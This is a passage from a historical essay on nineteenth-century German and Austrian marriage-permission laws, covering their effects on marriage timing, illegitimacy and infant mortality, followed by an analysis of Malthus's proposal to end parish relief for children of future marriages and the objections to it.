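|---|---|---|---|
| Wildberg, men | 29.3 | 30.6 | 28.2 |
| Wildberg, women | 28.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 |
| Ebhausen, men | 27.0 | 29.7 | 28.0 |
| Ebhausen, women | 25.7 | 28.9 | 28.0 |
| Auingen, men | 29.1 | 29.3 | 28.3 |
| Auingen, women | 28.2 | 27.8 | 27.9 |

In Ebhausen women were more than three years older when they married in the third quarter of the century than in the second. That could reflect the stricter law of 1852, the older couples who married around 1871, or hard times. Ages then fell in every row except women in Auingen, but Guinnane and Ogilvie warn against crediting repeal, because most of the fall came long afterwards. The immediate effect of repeal was, if anything, an increase in older brides and grooms. The average age at marriage is therefore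 a poor test of the rule, because it can rise when couples who had been kept waiting become free to marry.

In Feuerbach, a wine-growing village near Stuttgart, people married later and later between 1807 and 1832, when no legal restrictions on marriage were in force (Müller 2003, *Heiratsalter und Ehehindernisse in Stuttgart-Feuerbach im 19. und frühen 20. Jahrhundert*). Müller attributes the rise in age to economic pressure. Late marriage under the marriage law of 1833 therefore does not prove that the law was responsible.

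Marriage ages in Feuerbach began to fall only after the restrictions ended in the 1870s. From 1880, men from the higher social groups married later relative to other men than they had before, while wage workers could marry earlier. The councils had distrusted these workers most, so we would expect this change if the rule had been delaying their marriages. But Feuerbach was also industrialising, and steady factory wages would have helped the same men to marry.

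### Tyrol, where people already married late

Tyrol applied its marriage rule severely, but Mantl found that the restrictions there weighed most heavily in areas where people already tended to marry late and seldom. She argues that where marriage habits did change, people were adapting old customs to new living and working conditions, and that the new wage earners put off marriage or gave it up for material reasons.

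If she is right, much of the low marriage rate in these areas would have remained without the law. The same local attitudes to property may have produced both strict councils and late marriage. But the rule must have made a difference to some couples, since many appealed to the governor's office and evidently thought a wedding worth a long dispute with the authorities.

Couples could face many other barriers in Innichen, a market town in the Dolomites that is now in Italy. Lanzinger found that the council there was stricter than the law. The law was aimed at groups such as day labourers and apprentices, but nearly every couple had to show the priest a permit. In 1873 the district authorities reprimanded the council for deciding applications that were no longer its business, but the council continued to decide them.

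Around 1800 an outsider paid one and a half times a night watchman's yearly wage for citizenship in Innichen. A couple also needed somewhere to live. One child usually inherited all of a family's property, and custom and law discouraged dividing farms. The townspeople resisted new houses. When Johann Zeberle, a road worker for the imperial government, wanted to build one, the council refused, and in 1779 the provincial government had to order it to give him a plot. Twenty years later the town had 128 houses, and the number stayed the same until the last third of the nineteenth century.

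People in this part of Tyrol married very late or not at all. In 1880 about half of the women aged 51 to 60 in the district of Lienz, which included Innichen, were single, as were 44 per cent of the men. In the neighbouring Italian-speaking district of Ampezzo, 28 per cent of the women and 23 per cent of the men were single. In Innichen, the average age at first marriage in the second half of the nineteenth century was 31.5 for women and 34.5 for men.

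The effect of the 1820 permission rule is hard to detect in the ages at which people married before 1850. Women in Innichen married at 28.5 on average between 1750 and 1799 and at 28.0 between 1800 and 1849, while the average for men rose slightly, from 30.0 to 30.8. The number of weddings dropped in the 1820s, when the rule came in, and again after 1850, when local trades were losing their markets. Because houses and farms were so scarce, repealing the permission rule alone might have enabled fewer additional marriages in Innichen than it did in Wildberg.

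### What else changed around 1870

The marriage booms in Württemberg are the strongest evidence that the rule kept couples from marrying, but other things changed in the same years. Württemberg abolished its guilds in 1864, German unification brought freedom of movement, the wars of 1866 and 1870–1871 took young men away from home, and industry was growing.

Economic conditions could also affect the number of weddings. Guinnane and Ogilvie (2008), in *Institutions and Demographic Responses to Shocks*, found that marriages in Wildberg and Ebhausen between 1646 and 1870 were especially sensitive to changes in grain prices. A few good years might therefore have produced a small rise in marriages without any change in the law. But the permission rule could itself explain some of this sensitivity, if councils refused more couples in bad years.

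Growth is still unlikely to explain the whole boom. Wildberg and Ebhausen both shrank in the second half of the century, and the few small factories that opened there after 1850 did not last. The railway is harder to rule out, because it reached the Wildberg and Ebhausen area in the 1870s and Auingen's only in the 1890s, so the places with the larger booms also got the railway earlier. But a railway should have had a lasting effect on the local economy, and the number of weddings soon fell back.

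War can explain why couples put off their weddings for a year or two, but not why others had been waiting since the 1840s. Knodel's comparison also helps separate the effect of war from that of the marriage laws, because men from the states with free marriage fought in the same wars.

The effect of ending the guilds is much harder to separate from the effect of ending the marriage rule. Once the guilds had gone, a journeyman could open a workshop without their consent and show the council that he had an independent trade, which made the permission rule easier to satisfy while it was still in force. Some of the weddings of the later 1860s must be due to both changes, and the marriage registers alone can't show how much each contributed.

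The wedding booms in villages like these happened even though freedom of movement probably reduced the number of weddings there, by making it easier for young people to leave for the towns and marry there instead.

The evidence favours Guinnane and Ogilvie's conclusion that the rule was a binding constraint, at least in Württemberg during the rule's last decades. It does not give a reliable total of the marriages prevented. Many of the weddings in the boom had only been delayed, and the boom does not include couples who had died, separated or left the country by 1871.

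### Leaving in order to marry

People could escape the rule by emigrating. Guinnane and Ogilvie argue that the marriage restrictions, together with the shortage of farms and masterships, gave people a strong reason to leave Württemberg, and very large numbers went to America and eastern Europe. In the three communities they studied, births exceeded deaths by enough to imply that people were continually leaving.

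Of the people who died in Wildberg aged 50 or over between 1875 and 1899, 19 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women had never married. Guinnane and Ogilvie think this is because men who could not marry were more likely than women in the same position to leave for places where single people of their sex had better opportunities, not because men found it easier to marry.

Emigration makes the effect of the rule look smaller than it was in the places that enforced it. A refused man who left for America no longer counted as a bachelor in Wildberg, and he was not there to add to the marriage boom when the rule ended. But the marriage law did not cause every departure. Emigrants also left because of hunger and the lack of land or work, and the poverty that led a council to refuse a man gave him other reasons to go.

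Not everyone could leave, either. Lanzinger could not estimate how many people emigrated from Innichen, but those she could trace often had craft training and a realistic chance of making a living elsewhere. A labourer with no savings would have found it harder to pay for the journey, unless his commune wanted him gone and helped with the cost.

For couples who did emigrate, the rule changed where they could marry but may not have stopped them from marrying. Antonia Wittel, whose commune paid for her passage to America, took her fiancé and her youngest child with her. If the couple married on arrival, Württemberg's registers would not include their wedding, even though the rule had not prevented it.

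## Births outside marriage and what happened to the children

Magdalene Schneider had two children while she and Wendelin Raidt waited for permission to marry. Official statistics counted such children as births outside marriage, and historians have used these counts to judge whether the permission rule reduced births or mainly made more children illegitimate.

### The illegitimacy ratio before and after repeal

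In Württemberg, the share of births that occurred outside marriage rose while the rule was in force. Lipp puts it at about 10 per cent in the 1830s and 18 per cent by the end of the 1850s, with some regions above 30 per cent. Matz, as reported by Guinnane and Ogilvie, found a smaller rise, from about 12 per cent in the 1830s and 1840s to 16 per cent in the late 1850s.

Lipp's figure for 1850 is 12.9 per cent, so the two accounts agree about the middle of the period. They differ over the start and the peak, perhaps because they use different years. A peak taken from a single year would be higher than one averaged over several.

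Counting stillbirths could also affect the figures. Illegitimate children were more often stillborn, so leaving stillbirths out lowers the ratio. Klüsener and Goldstein (2012), in *The Long-Standing Demographic East-West-Divide in Germany*, trace births outside marriage over almost four centuries, but their series includes stillbirths only before 1872. The effect is too small to explain the gap between Lipp's and Matz's figures. If 4 per cent of legitimate and 8 per cent of illegitimate children were stillborn, a ratio of 18 per cent among all births would be about 17.4 per cent among live births.

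In Bavaria, where communes could veto the marriages of couples who had only their wages, 20 to 25 per cent of births were outside marriage in the middle of the nineteenth century. In West Prussia, where people could marry freely, the share was 6 per cent in 1850. Lipp says that the share in German states with free marriage was generally about half that in states with restrictions.

That contrast depends on which regions one compares. Klüsener and Goldstein divide Germany along the later border between East and West Germany. Most of the eastern part had no marriage restrictions and most of the western part did, yet their average illegitimacy ratios were very similar in the mid-nineteenth century. West Prussia, which lay further east than either part, was a convenient example for Lipp's argument.

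The changes after repeal are better evidence. The illegitimacy ratio fell in the west and stayed level in the east, and it fell most where the rules had been strictest. According to Lipp, Württemberg's ratio dropped from 18 to 8 per cent within four years of the repeal in 1871, and in some regions of southern Germany it dropped from 25 to 11 per cent. Guinnane and Ogilvie found that in Wildberg, Ebhausen and Auingen it immediately fell by about half and stayed lower for the rest of the century.

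Lipp's starting figure for Württemberg may be too high. She puts births outside marriage at 18 per cent both in the late 1850s and at the time of repeal, although the kingdom began easing the rule in 1862. If the share was already falling in the 1860s, it fell less after 1871 than she suggests, but the easier rule might have caused the earlier fall too. She also dates the Bavarian fall from 1871, three years after Bavaria removed most of its barriers to marriage.

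Her statement that Württemberg's ratio later settled at 4 per cent also needs caution. The average for the German Empire was about 9 per cent between 1872 and 1900, and the ratio in western Germany was still about 9 per cent in the late 1920s. A ratio of 4 per cent in Württemberg is possible but would have been unusually low.

### Why a higher ratio does not mean more births

A marriage rule can raise the illegitimacy ratio while reducing the number of children. In a hypothetical district with 100 births a year, 10 are outside marriage. A new rule leads to 12 fewer births within marriage, but 6 of those children are born outside marriage instead. Total births fall to 94, and the share outside marriage rises from 10% to about 17%.

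| | Before the rule | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Births within marriage | 90 | 78 |
| Births outside marriage | 10 | 16 |
| All births | 100 | 94 |
| Illegitimacy ratio | 10% | 17% |

A critic could correctly point out that the ratio has risen by more than two thirds, and a defender that six fewer children are born each year.

If none of the refused couples had children, there would be 88 births, 10 of them outside marriage, and the ratio would still rise, to 11 per cent. If they had as many children as they would have had in marriage, there would still be 100 births and the ratio would be 22 per cent. A rising ratio alone therefore can't show whether the rule prevented births.

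The same problem affects the fall after repeal. More weddings lead to more births within marriage, which lowers the ratio even if unmarried women have as many children as before. But this could not have produced a fall as large as the one Lipp reports. Suppose 18 of every 100 births were outside marriage before repeal and the number stayed at 18. For the ratio to fall to 8 per cent, births within marriage would have to rise from 82 to 207, for a total of 225. There is no sign of such an increase in the Württemberg evidence.

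The number of births outside marriage must therefore have fallen too. If total births rose by a tenth, from 100 to 110, a ratio of 8 per cent would mean about 9 births outside marriage, half as many as before. The most likely explanation is that many couples who would have had children outside marriage under the old rule now married first.

### Whether the rule reduced the number of children

Knodel argues in *Law, Marriage and Illegitimacy in Nineteenth-Century Germany* that the laws did much less to limit births than to prevent marriages, because illegitimacy fell when they were repealed. If couples who had been having children outside marriage started having them within it, the laws had changed the status of those children without preventing their birth.

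This reasoning works only for children who were born. A couple who lived apart for five years while they waited for permission to marry added nothing to the count of illegitimate births, so a fall in illegitimacy after repeal can't show how many such couples there were.

Guinnane and Ogilvie put more weight on these missing children, arguing that women excluded from marriage had far fewer children than wives did. Married women in their twenties in the three communities had more than 500 births per thousand women a year, or about one child every two years. Married couples did little to limit births until late in the century, so those who married late could not easily make up for the lost years by having children faster.

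A rough calculation supports their view. Women who married in Wildberg between 1825 and 1849 were about 29 on average, and about a fifth of women never married. Ignoring widowhood and early death, the average woman would have spent about 18 years unmarried and 17 married between the ages of 15 and 50. If 16 per cent of births were outside marriage, as in Württemberg in the late 1850s, women had less than a fifth as many children per year of single life as per year of marriage.

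But that comparison overstates what a council achieved by refusing a particular couple. Single women included girls of 16 and servants with no partner, and most of them would have been childless under any law. Schneider and Raidt, who stayed together, had children about as quickly as a married couple would have.

The strongest evidence that the rule reduced births is the brief baby boom that Guinnane and Ogilvie found after repeal. It followed a marriage boom and was large in Wildberg and Ebhausen and smaller in Auingen. Their totals include illegitimate children, so if the couples who were now free to marry had already been having as many children as married couples, their weddings would have changed the status of later children but not the number of births.

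Some of the extra births, like the weddings, had probably only been delayed, and couples who had emigrated may have had their children abroad. The size of the boom therefore doesn't measure how many children the rule had prevented.

Knodel's conclusion is compatible with Guinnane and Ogilvie's. The rule seems to have reduced total births, but by much less than it reduced births within marriage. In the invented district, total births fell by 6 and births within marriage by 12. The true proportion in Württemberg is uncertain, and it must have varied with how many couples stayed together after being refused permission to marry.

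Even if women excluded from marriage had fewer children, the population need not have grown slowly. Württemberg's councils decided who could marry, but they had no control over how many children married couples had. Guinnane and Ogilvie contrast Württemberg with England, where a larger share of people married but couples had fewer children. They think the effect on population growth may have been similar.

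### Changing morals, failed courtships and late inheritance

Marriage laws can't explain the whole rise in illegitimacy, which occurred in many parts of Europe in the eighteenth century and the first half of the nineteenth. In the Saxon city of Leipzig, the illegitimacy ratio rose from 3 per cent in 1696–1700 to 14 per cent in 1731–1735, according to figures that Klüsener and Goldstein cite. Some of Württemberg's increase may be part of this wider trend.

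In the 1970s, the historians Edward Shorter and W. R. Lee disagreed about why illegitimate births had risen, with Bavaria as their main test case. Shorter saw the rise as part of a sexual revolution, in which young people moved away from the values that the church and older marriage customs had upheld. Lee thought economic change was breaking down courtship. In Sumnall's summary of Lee's view, new opportunities outside the village weakened the community's power over young people's behaviour, so a man who had made a woman pregnant could more easily leave instead of marrying her.

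If Shorter was right, many unmarried parents may not have wanted a wedding, and a law restricting marriage would have made little difference to them. On Lee's account, more of them had expected to marry.

Guinnane and Ogilvie describe a similar disagreement about the effects of the permission rule itself. One view is that people who could not marry had little reason to respect the rules of family life, so some women had children by several men. The other is that couples who were refused permission lived as much like married couples as they could. Lipp found examples of both. Jacob Gerber and Pauline Maier raised their children together for years, while other women moved between partners in the hope of marrying and became more likely to be left alone with each further child.

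Illegitimacy in Württemberg fell quickly after repeal, which counts against a change in morals as the main cause. Sexual values are unlikely to have reversed within four years, but couples who had long wanted to marry could do so at once. Guinnane and Ogilvie more cautiously conclude that the fall proves the rule affected illegitimacy but does not, by itself, show how. Repeal might also have helped women in unstable relationships, because the men they met could now marry them.

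Lipp also rejects the idea that people in Württemberg had come to accept births outside marriage. Village records contain many conflicts in which unmarried mothers suffered the shame of having no father for their child. Attitudes in Bavaria may have been more relaxed. Klüsener and Goldstein, drawing on a later article by Shorter, report that a Bavarian farmer's son traditionally could not marry until he inherited the farm, at about 34. Many couples did not wait that long to have children, and even the upper class widely accepted this.

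Late inheritance helps to explain why Bavarian illegitimacy was high both before and after the strictest marriage laws. The share of births outside marriage was already notable in the eighteenth century, though older restrictions on marriage existed then too. The reform of 1868 removed most of the legal barriers, but central and eastern Bavaria still had a high illegitimacy rate at the end of the nineteenth century. This rate is the number of births per unmarried woman, so unlike the share, it doesn't rise merely because fewer women are married.

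Illegitimacy was also high in eastern Germany, where poor people were free to marry. Large estates there employed landless workers, many of whom came for the season and slept in dormitories far from home. Klüsener and Goldstein suggest that neighbours and the church had less control over these workers than over villagers in the west. More of the births outside marriage came between December and June, which fits conceptions during the farming season from March to September. By the late 1920s, 18 per cent of births in the area that later became East Germany were outside marriage, twice the western figure.

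### The Gurk valley after repeal

In the Gurk valley in Carinthia, a province of southern Austria, illegitimacy stayed extremely high after the end of the permission rule. Sumnall found that between 1870 and 1945 more than half of all births there were outside marriage in nearly every year. In the western parishes the ratio peaked at 90 per cent in the 1880s and 1890s, well after the repeal of 1868. (She calls these figures illegitimacy rates, but they are shares of all births.)

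Repeal increased marriage in the Austrian Alps as a whole, but landless people in the Gurk valley did not marry in larger numbers. In neighbouring Styria, the change was also limited, and illegitimacy continued to rise steadily.

Sumnall attributes the valley's pattern mainly to property. One child, often the eldest son, inherited the whole farm and had to pay the other children their shares. The heir might wait years to take over, and his siblings might wait again until he could afford to pay them. Meanwhile they could not set up their own households. Falling farm incomes and heavy debts made the wait longer.

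The farms also needed many servants, who lived in the farmer's household. Servant couples often could not live together, but they could have children, who could also become servants. Births outside marriage thus supplied labour to the same farms whose inheritance customs kept people single.

Most local priests accepted stable unmarried couples. One priest remembered a devout parishioner with five illegitimate children, whose character nobody doubted because she had never had the chance to marry. But an earlier priest refused to baptise illegitimate children, so the townspeople locked him in a cupboard in his rectory until he gave way.

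After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, the new government rescheduled farm debts, and the valley's ratio fell to about 30 per cent for the first time. Debt may have been keeping couples from marrying, but the Nazi state also put unmarried mothers under close surveillance, the war took young men away, and the ratio rose again after 1941. Sumnall concludes that local courtship customs mattered as well as land and debt.

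The difference between the Gurk valley and Württemberg suggests that the effect of repeal depended on what else kept couples from marrying. Many people in Württemberg were ready to marry as soon as the law allowed it, while a couple in the Gurk valley who had permission could still lack a house, a farm and a way to live together.

### Stillbirth and early death

In Wildberg, Ebhausen and Auingen, illegitimate children were about twice as likely as legitimate ones to be stillborn, according to the parish registers. Guinnane and Ogilvie suggest that unmarried women were more likely to have to keep working late in pregnancy, and that they were poorer and less integrated into the community.

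Illegitimate children who were born alive were also more likely to die early. Among all infants in these communities, about 22 to 36 per cent died before their first birthday, depending on the period, and in the worst periods up to half of all children died before they were five. About half of the infant deaths came in the first month. Guinnane and Ogilvie connect these early deaths with a lack of breastfeeding, which exposed newborns to stomach and bowel infections from substitute foods. Breastfeeding was presumably especially difficult for a maidservant who had to return to work soon after giving birth.

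The marriage rule probably caused only part of the difference. Councils refused couples largely because they were poor, and poverty would have endangered their children even if the parents had married. Still, an unmarried mother might lose her job or have to live apart from the child's father, and marriage could reduce these risks.

Illegitimacy also explains little of the general rise in German infant mortality. *Infant Mortality in Germany in the 19th Century* (Gehrmann, 2012) cites an estimate by the historian Reinhard Spree that deaths of illegitimate children accounted for only about a tenth of it. Feeding customs and women's workloads were more important. Each illegitimate child could still have been at much higher risk. For example, if 15 per cent of children were illegitimate and 40 per cent of them died in infancy, compared with 30 per cent of the others, the overall rate would be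 31.5 per cent, only 1.5 percentage points above the rate for legitimate children.

Some mothers killed their newborn children. Lipp reports that courts in Württemberg convicted 60 women of infanticide and 92 of concealing a birth between 1836 and 1848, or about five and seven a year respectively. In 1848 Maria Scheuing, the daughter of a forest warden in Lorch, suffocated her fifth illegitimate child and received twelve years in prison. Convictions leave out undiscovered cases, and they can't show how many of the women could have married under a freer law.

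Infanticide was also a concern in states without a general marriage rule. Prussia's civil code of 1794 required a man to compensate a woman he had made pregnant and to support the child. Klüsener and Goldstein write that the purpose of this requirement was to reduce infanticide and the number of undernourished children. Prussia withdrew some of these protections in 1854.

### What the law owed an illegitimate child

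An illegitimate child's claim on its father depended on where it was born. Bavaria's civil code of 1756, like Prussia's, gave the child a right to the father's support. According to Klüsener and Goldstein, the Bavarian code also gave illegitimate children the same inheritance rights as legitimate ones. In the Prussian Rhineland, Baden and the part of Bavaria west of the Rhine, French law or codes based on it did not allow anyone to search for the father, so a man could avoid his duties by refusing to acknowledge the child.

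Irnstötter's (2023) study of false entries in Lower Austrian baptismal registers, *Zur Vermeidung der Illegitimität* ("On Avoiding Illegitimacy"), describes Emperor Joseph II's reforms of Austrian law on illegitimacy. In 1783 he abolished the official "stain" of illegitimate birth, which had kept people out of guilds and public posts. His civil code of 1786 gave the children of two single parents the same family rights as legitimate children. The government reversed most of this second reform in 1791, the year after his death.

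The Civil Code of 1811 kept the principle that illegitimate birth should not harm a person's public standing or career, but it excluded illegitimate children from the rights of the family. They took their mother's surname and could inherit from her, but they had no automatic claim on the estate of their father or any grandparent. The father had to pay for their keep, at a lower standard than for a legitimate child. If he could not pay, the duty passed to the mother.

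Even this support was often hard to obtain. A father might be poor, unwilling or gone, and a single mother usually had little power to make him pay. A maidservant who had a child could lose her job and, with it, her home. Such a mother usually had little to leave her child.

Parents who married after their child's birth could apply to have the child declared legitimate. The government of Lower Austria received 638 such applications in 1845. A quarter of these couples had married within a year of the birth, but more than a third had taken at least three years. Irnstötter thinks many of them had lacked either the means or the wish to marry when the child was born. Some may have been waiting for official consent, which Lower Austria still required.

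Statistics of births outside marriage normally include children whose parents later married, so they overstate the number who grew up illegitimate. In Vienna in 1886, the first year with figures, 12.7 per cent of illegitimate children became legitimate through their parents' marriage.

### Parents who had their children registered as legitimate

Some unmarried parents in Lower Austria told the priest at their child's baptism that they were married. Austria used church registers as its official record of births, and courts accepted an entry as full proof. The child was therefore legitimate in law until someone proved otherwise.

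Irnstötter examined 22 cases between 1805 and 1850 in which the provincial authorities dealt with such an entry. The parents ranged from nobles to labourers, though none came from the farming population. Many had lived together for years as if married or were already planning a wedding. This made the claim easier to sustain, since their neighbours would have had little reason to question it.

Parents who could marry soon had a lawful way to make their child legitimate, so a false entry was most useful to those who could not marry or who wanted to hide that they had married late. Irnstötter includes both delayed and forbidden marriages among the motives for false entries. The law forbade some marriages for reasons other than poverty, such as close kinship.

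In October 1813 the government in Vienna responded to several of these deceptions with detailed instructions to the clergy, who now had to check what parents or midwives told them against witnesses or documents. The government also made false registration a crime and began correcting entries on its own initiative. It became less strict in the second quarter of the century, when officials increasingly regarded a child's status as a private family matter.

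The 22 cases can't show how common the practice was, because Irnstötter could find only entries that someone had challenged. Children whose parents were never caught remain in the registers as legitimate, so the official count of births outside marriage in Lower Austria must be at least slightly too low.

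## Malthus's plan to end relief for future children, and the dispute over forbidding marriage

The German and Austrian laws tried to stop poor couples from marrying, but Malthus wanted England to leave marriage free and withhold parish relief. He published this plan in 1803, in the second edition of his *Essay*, and kept it in every later edition through the sixth and last, in 1826.

### What the plan said

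In *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, Malthus proposed a law that would permanently deny parish relief to children whose parents married more than a year after the date of the law, and to illegitimate children born more than two years after it.

People often summarise this as a refusal of relief to every child born after a certain date. For legitimate children, however, the date that counted was their parents' wedding. Malthus explained this in an appendix to the third edition, which *Parallel Chapters from the First and Second Editions* reprints. Couples who were already married would keep their claim to relief, and so would couples who married during the year of notice, along with all their children. If the law had taken effect on 1 January 1804, the results would have looked like this:

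| Child | Claim to parish relief |
|---|---|
| Born 1815, parents married in 1800 | Yes |
| Born 1815, parents married in June 1804 | Yes |
| Born November 1805, parents married in March 1805 | No |
| Born November 1805, parents unmarried | Yes |
| Born February 1806, parents unmarried | No |

Having two dates has an odd effect, as in the case of the two children born in November 1805. A woman pregnant in March 1805 could preserve her child's claim by staying single but would lose it by marrying the father. Malthus, a clergyman, can hardly have wanted this. He may have allowed more time for illegitimate births because a couple who married just after the one-year date would not normally have a child until late in the second year anyway.

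The exclusion lasted for life. It also seems to have covered the parents, since Malthus wrote in the appendix that people who married after the year of notice would be "out of the pale of relief". If Jakob, the mason in the invented example, fell from his scaffold, the parish would refuse to help him or his child.

Malthus expected the poor rates to fall rapidly within a few years and to disappear in "no great length of time". They might well have begun to fall soon, but the last claims would have come much later than he implied. A woman who married at 20 in 1804 could have had a child in 1826, and that child, if he never married, could still have asked for relief at 70, in 1896.

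Under Malthus's plan, the clergy would make the law known. After reading the banns, the announcement in church of a coming wedding, the clergyman would briefly tell the congregation that every man had a duty to support his own children and that it was wrong, even immoral, to marry without a prospect of doing so. He would add that public relief had harmed the poor and that the country had to give it up. The address came late for the couple about to marry, but younger people in the congregation would have heard it many times before they considered marriage.

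Families without a claim on the parish could still turn to private charity. Malthus expected that charitable people would be able to help all those in extreme want. He worried more that donors would give too freely and encourage others to be careless.

The two dates stayed the same from 1803 to 1826, but Malthus softened the language around them. In 1803 he wrote that the laws of nature had doomed the imprudent man and his family to starve, and that private donors should help them only very sparingly. By 1826 he wrote that nature had doomed them to "suffer", and he left them to the "uncertain support of private charity". He also dropped a notorious passage about a man born into a world where other people already own everything. If such a man's parents cannot feed him and nobody wants his labour, Malthus wrote in 1803, he has no right to any food: "At nature's mighty feast there is no vacant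 cover [place at table] for him". Collins notes in *Malthus and the feast* that these lines are missing from the later editions.

Malthus had been less strict in 1798. The first edition of the *Essay* already called for an end to the parish system, but it proposed workhouses, paid for by a national tax, as a last resort for people in desperate need. HET Website's *Malthusian Social Policy* quotes him as saying that "the fare should be hard" there, and anyone able to work would have to do so. The 1803 plan offered no such refuge to the children it excluded.

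### Why Malthus thought the plan was fair

Malthus believed that poor relief led people to marry without the means to raise children. In another chapter of the *Essay*, he describes a labourer who marries on wages that will barely keep two children and has five or six. When the money runs out, the man blames his wages, the parish, the greed of the rich, the institutions of society and perhaps Providence, but never himself. Malthus partly excuses him, because the upper classes have always told him that raising subjects for the king is a service to the country. But when his children grow up, they will compete for work and push wages down. Malthus concluded that labourers could raise their wages only by limiting the supply of labour, which they alone could do, by marrying later.

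Malthus was less certain than his reputation suggests about how strongly relief encouraged marriage. In 1803 he conceded that the poor laws "do not encourage marriage so much as might be expected from theory". Many labourers were too proud to take parish relief, or disliked how parish officers gave it, and so avoided marriages that would have made them depend on it. This weakens his case, because if relief persuades few people to marry, withdrawing it will deter few, and most of the children denied relief will be born anyway.

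Malthus intended the notice to make the plan fair to adults. He compared the plan with a proposal to cap the poor rate at its existing level. Under the cap, someone who fell into need after the parish had spent the money would get nothing, while an equally needy neighbour who had asked earlier would get help. If the parish instead divided the money among all claimants, people who had done nothing wrong would get less as the number of claimants grew. Neither method would give a young labourer a clear warning before he married. Malthus argued that because his plan did, a labourer who ignored the warning could not justly complain.

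Malthus also expected parents to behave differently once they knew that nobody else had to support their children. He recalled hearing "a hard-working good sort of man" suggest that he could best provide for his wife and six children by deserting them, since the parish would then have to take them in. Malthus blamed the law for this temptation. He could hardly believe that ten men would be wicked enough to leave a woman and child who they knew depended entirely on them.

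That may be right about many deserters, but it doesn't help a father who stays and can't earn. Malthus thought that even in a society of prudent couples, a few would suffer misfortunes that no foresight could prevent. The plan left such people to charity, although they had done what the clergyman's address told them to.

A more general argument, that the poor have no right to support, lay behind these practical ones. In the appendix, Malthus asks the reader to imagine a country that has divided its property equally. Half the people let their numbers grow only as fast as their harvests, and remain as rich as they were. The other half marry at puberty and become miserably poor. He sees no reason why the second half should have a claim on the first, and thinks such a claim would soon make everyone equally wretched. Since the land can't feed everyone who would be born if all people married young,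 he concludes that they can't all have a right to be fed.

The conclusion needs another premise, because a country that cannot feed everyone who could be born may still be able to feed everyone alive. Malthus saw this. He admitted that some of the mutton he expected to eat that day would do much more good to a labourer who had tasted no meat for a week, and he said he would readily grant a right to support if meeting such needs did not create more of them. His denial of the right therefore rests on the claim that relief leads to more poor children, a claim he had qualified in 1803.

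In 1817, Malthus added the complaint that the poor laws were dishonest. They promised to maintain people who could not support themselves and to find work for them, and he argued that the hardship of 1815 to 1817 had proved that the country did not keep this promise. If so, he could say that his plan would withdraw less than the laws promised. But relief that arrives late or falls short still feeds people, and its failures could equally be a reason to spend more.

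### Why he would not forbid the marriages

Malthus thought it "clearly an immoral act" to marry without a prospect of supporting a family, but he insisted that a man should have "the most perfect liberty" to do it. He reasoned that poverty was already a direct and severe punishment for the offender, and that it harmed the rest of society only "remotely and feebly". He therefore thought the state had no need to add a punishment of its own, and would only make itself hated as an "executioner" by adding one.

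A Württemberg council could not have reasoned this way. It owed relief to its members, so a poor family's troubles quickly became an expense for taxpayers. The harm to society became remote only once society stopped paying for relief, so Malthus's defence of free marriage depended on his plan to end relief. A state that kept a duty of relief would have needed a different reason for letting couples marry freely.

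Malthus disliked forcing people to marry just as much as forbidding them to. When English parish officers caught the father of an illegitimate child, they commonly threatened him with jail to make him marry the mother. Malthus called this a shallow policy, because the parish would probably end up with three or four children to support instead of one. He also found it scandalous to make a man swear a false vow in church. He wrote that a man who had seduced a woman by promising marriage deserved severe punishment, but not one that made her miserable for life.

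Malthus thought that every man clearly had a duty to support his children, legitimate or not, so it would be just to give society "any power to enforce it" that was likely to work. He doubted that any such power would work half as well as the general knowledge that children had only their parents to rely on. His principle would allow a law that made parents pay for their children's keep in advance, but he didn't discuss one, and a labourer with no savings could not have obeyed it.

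### The innocent child

The plan punished children for what their parents had done. Malthus accepted that it might seem hard for a mother and her children, who were "guilty of no particular crime", to suffer for the father's conduct. He answered that this was an invariable law of nature, and that people should be very sure of their reasons before trying to counteract it.

Malthus defended his answer by citing the Ten Commandments, in which God says he will visit the sins of the fathers upon the children. He argued that human life could hardly work any other way. Everyone gains something from their parents' prudence, good name and hard work, or loses something by their faults. Parents know this, which is one reason they take such trouble over their children's education and prospects. Even people who no longer care how their vices affect them are often anxious to spare their children. If a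 man could abandon his family without harming them, Malthus thought, many husbands who were tired of marriage would leave.

Much of this description is true. No law could make children independent of their parents' conduct, and fear for their children does restrain many people, but neither fact shows that the public should refuse to reduce the harm. When a father carelessly starts a fire, his child also suffers for his conduct, and the neighbours still carry the child out of the house. Malthus wanted the law to punish parents who deserted or deliberately ill-treated their children. He therefore accepted that the public should sometimes protect a child from the natural consequences of having bad parents, and he needed a separate reason why that protection should not include food.

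Malthus argued for ending relief to future children because relief leads more people to have children they cannot support. But the threat of losing relief deters only parents who think ahead and care about their children. It has no effect on a man who is indifferent to his children or never expects to be poor, and his children then bear the penalty even though it prevented nothing. Those children may well be the ones who most need help from outside the family.

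Suppose that couples who will later need relief have 100 children a year. If the plan deters 60 of these births, 40 children grow up without relief, and Malthus could argue that it has greatly reduced the number of poor children, including those the 40 would later have had themselves. If it deters only 10, 90 children grow up without relief. The children are equally innocent in both cases, so the argument for accepting their hardship depends almost entirely on how many births the plan deters.

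A year's notice does not help the child either, who did not exist to receive it. Malthus wrote that nobody under his plan would be "either deceived or injured", so nobody could justly complain. This is a fair claim about a couple who had heard the clergyman's warning, but it leaves out their hungry daughter, who never agreed to anything. Malthus wrote elsewhere that children "certainly" have a right to their parents' support and protection, but this right does little for a child whose parents are dead or have nothing.

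Malthus's remarks on abandoned infants suggest why he found the objection easier to dismiss than many readers did. "The infant is, comparatively speaking, of little value to the society", he wrote, because other children will soon take its place. He thought its main value lay in its parents' affection for it, and if they felt none, society need not take over their role. He pointed out that infants in the care of London parishes generally died within a year, so society lost the same number of lives under either system. In these remarks he considered the child's value to its parents and society, but not what the child itself would lose.

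Private charity could have reduced the harm to children denied relief, but Malthus's plan could deter labourers from marrying early only if that charity was uncertain, and an infant can't live for long on uncertain support. If labourers learned that a neighbour would always feed their children, they would have as little reason to wait before marrying as they had under the poor law.

### Critics and supporters

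Bonar's *Malthus and his work*, a sympathetic study from 1885, counts more than twenty published replies to the *Essay* before its second edition and says that refutations kept appearing for thirty years. Many of the critics had never read the book. The public came to believe that Malthus wanted to forbid all marriage, which is especially unfair because he firmly defended the freedom to marry. Nassau Senior, a leading professor of political economy, later admitted that he had criticised the opinions people attributed to Malthus without checking what Malthus had written.

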